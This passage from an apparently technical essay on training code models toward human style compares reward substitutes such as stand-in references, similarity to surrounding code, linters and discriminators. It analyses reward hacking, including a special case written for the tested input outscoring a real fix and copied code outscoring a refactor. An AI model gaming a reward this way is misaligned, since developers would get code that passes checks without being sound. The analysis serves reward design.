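The difficulty is more basic for style, because the target is whatever the policy already writes most often. Training therefore reinforces the policy's habits instead of a person's. If the policy wraps most of its functions in a needless `try` block, the target will probably have one too. Training toward a single target also narrows those habits to one, which a KL penalty doesn't do.

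The choice of names is even more arbitrary. The grouping ignores names but the similarity score compares them, so training rewards whichever names occur in the first program of the largest group. Such a method could make a model's code more consistent. Making it more like human-written code would require another way to choose the target, such as having a reviewer pick the best of the groups that pass the tests.

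### The surrounding code

Most professional programming changes an existing project, and that project's code shows how its maintainers write. A reward could measure how closely generated code resembles the program being edited or similar functions elsewhere in the repository. No published experiment seems to have trained a model to follow a repository's conventions this way. CROCODIL's reward for small edits comes closest, but it still requires the developer's patch.

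Without that patch, a reward for staying close to the original is highest when nothing changes. Giving the reward only when the tests pass removes this loophole, and the smallest passing edit then earns the most. That is often the edit a maintainer wants, but if the proper repair means restructuring a loop, a two-line special case for the tested input, like the one in program E, is smaller and earns more reward.

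Comparing new code with its neighbours can also go wrong, by rewarding duplication. In the invoice example, the function most similar to `quote_text` is `invoice_text`. Suppose the reward compares the body of the corrected `quote_text`, line by line, with the original `invoice_text`. If the policy copies the discount rule, three of the four lines match and the difflib ratio is 0.75, whereas moving the rule into a shared function leaves no matching lines and a ratio of 0. The copy earns the higher reward, even though it makes a later change to the discount risky.

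Comparing habits would probably work better than comparing code. If 18 of a project's 20 functions have type annotations, a new function should have them too, whatever it does. The same approach works for naming, error handling and docstring layout. Many projects keep some of these rules in a linter configuration file, so a reward can run the linter with those settings. This misses conventions nobody has written down, such as sending every warning through `LOG_WARNING()`.

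Existing work on retrieval adds the surrounding code to the prompt but doesn't change the reward. According to Kadam, one study found that without such retrieval, GPT-3.5 reused none of a project's own functions and wrote redundant ones instead. In another study, models that received related functions sometimes copied them or overwrote the function they were asked to complete. A reward for closeness to the surrounding code would strengthen that tendency.

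A repository's conventions can also be bad or out of date. As agents write more of a project, its existing code becomes a less reliable sample of human style.

### A discriminator trained on other tasks

VARL's discriminator scores a program without seeing a human solution to the same task. In principle, developers could therefore train it on tasks that have human solutions and use its scores on tasks that have none.

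The discriminator's human-written and machine-written training examples should come from the same tasks, and new tasks without human examples should be used only for scoring. Suppose all the human examples are web applications, and the policy's programs for a new set of data-analysis tasks are added to the training data as machine-written code. The discriminator could then classify these programs correctly by their subject alone, and it would give every data-analysis program a score near 0, however well written. If the new tasks are kept out of training, the discriminator can still learn to recognise recent patterns in the policy's code that also occur on the old tasks, but not ways of gaining a high score that work only on the new ones.

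Style also differs between kinds of programming. People in programming contests rarely write docstrings or type annotations. A discriminator trained on their bug fixes, like VARL's, might classify a well-documented library function as machine-written, and the policy would learn to leave out documentation.

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on new problems from the same collection of contest programs, so their results don't show how well a discriminator transfers to other kinds of task. Scorers that predict whether an agent's patch will work provide some evidence. Yao, Zeng and colleagues tested several on attempts by two models, letting each scorer pick one attempt out of eight. OpenHands Critic, trained on other agents' work and used here on unfinished attempts, picked a working patch for 57.8% to 60.4% of issues with one model, where a random choice gave 58.6%. It was no better than chance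 with the other model either. SWE-RM, which scores complete attempts, beat chance by about three points with both models. These scorers predict correctness, and human style may transfer better or worse, but it would be unwise to assume that a discriminator works on a new kind of task without checking it against human code for that task.

### Comparing the substitutes

The table assumes that the reward also includes tests, except for the stand-in reference, which Yang and colleagues used without them.

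| Method | Needs | Rewards | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linter or quality analyser | A set of rules and severity weights | Code with few findings | Poor design, empty docstrings, needless splitting |
| Judge with a rubric | Written criteria, a capable model and human ratings to check it | Code that the judge thinks meets the criteria | Anything not in the rubric, and criteria met in name only |
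| Stand-in reference | Many samples per task | The policy's most common structure | Shared bugs, rarer good solutions, human habits |
| Closeness to the edited program | The original code | Small changes | Repairs that need restructuring |
| Closeness to similar functions | A repository with good code in it | Code that resembles its neighbours | Duplication, and bad habits the project already has |
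| Project conventions | Consistent habits or a linter configuration | Matching annotations, names and error handling | Unwritten rules, and whether the design is sound |
| Discriminator from other tasks | Human solutions to related tasks | Features that were typical of human code there | Differences between kinds of programming, and tricks specific to the new tasks |
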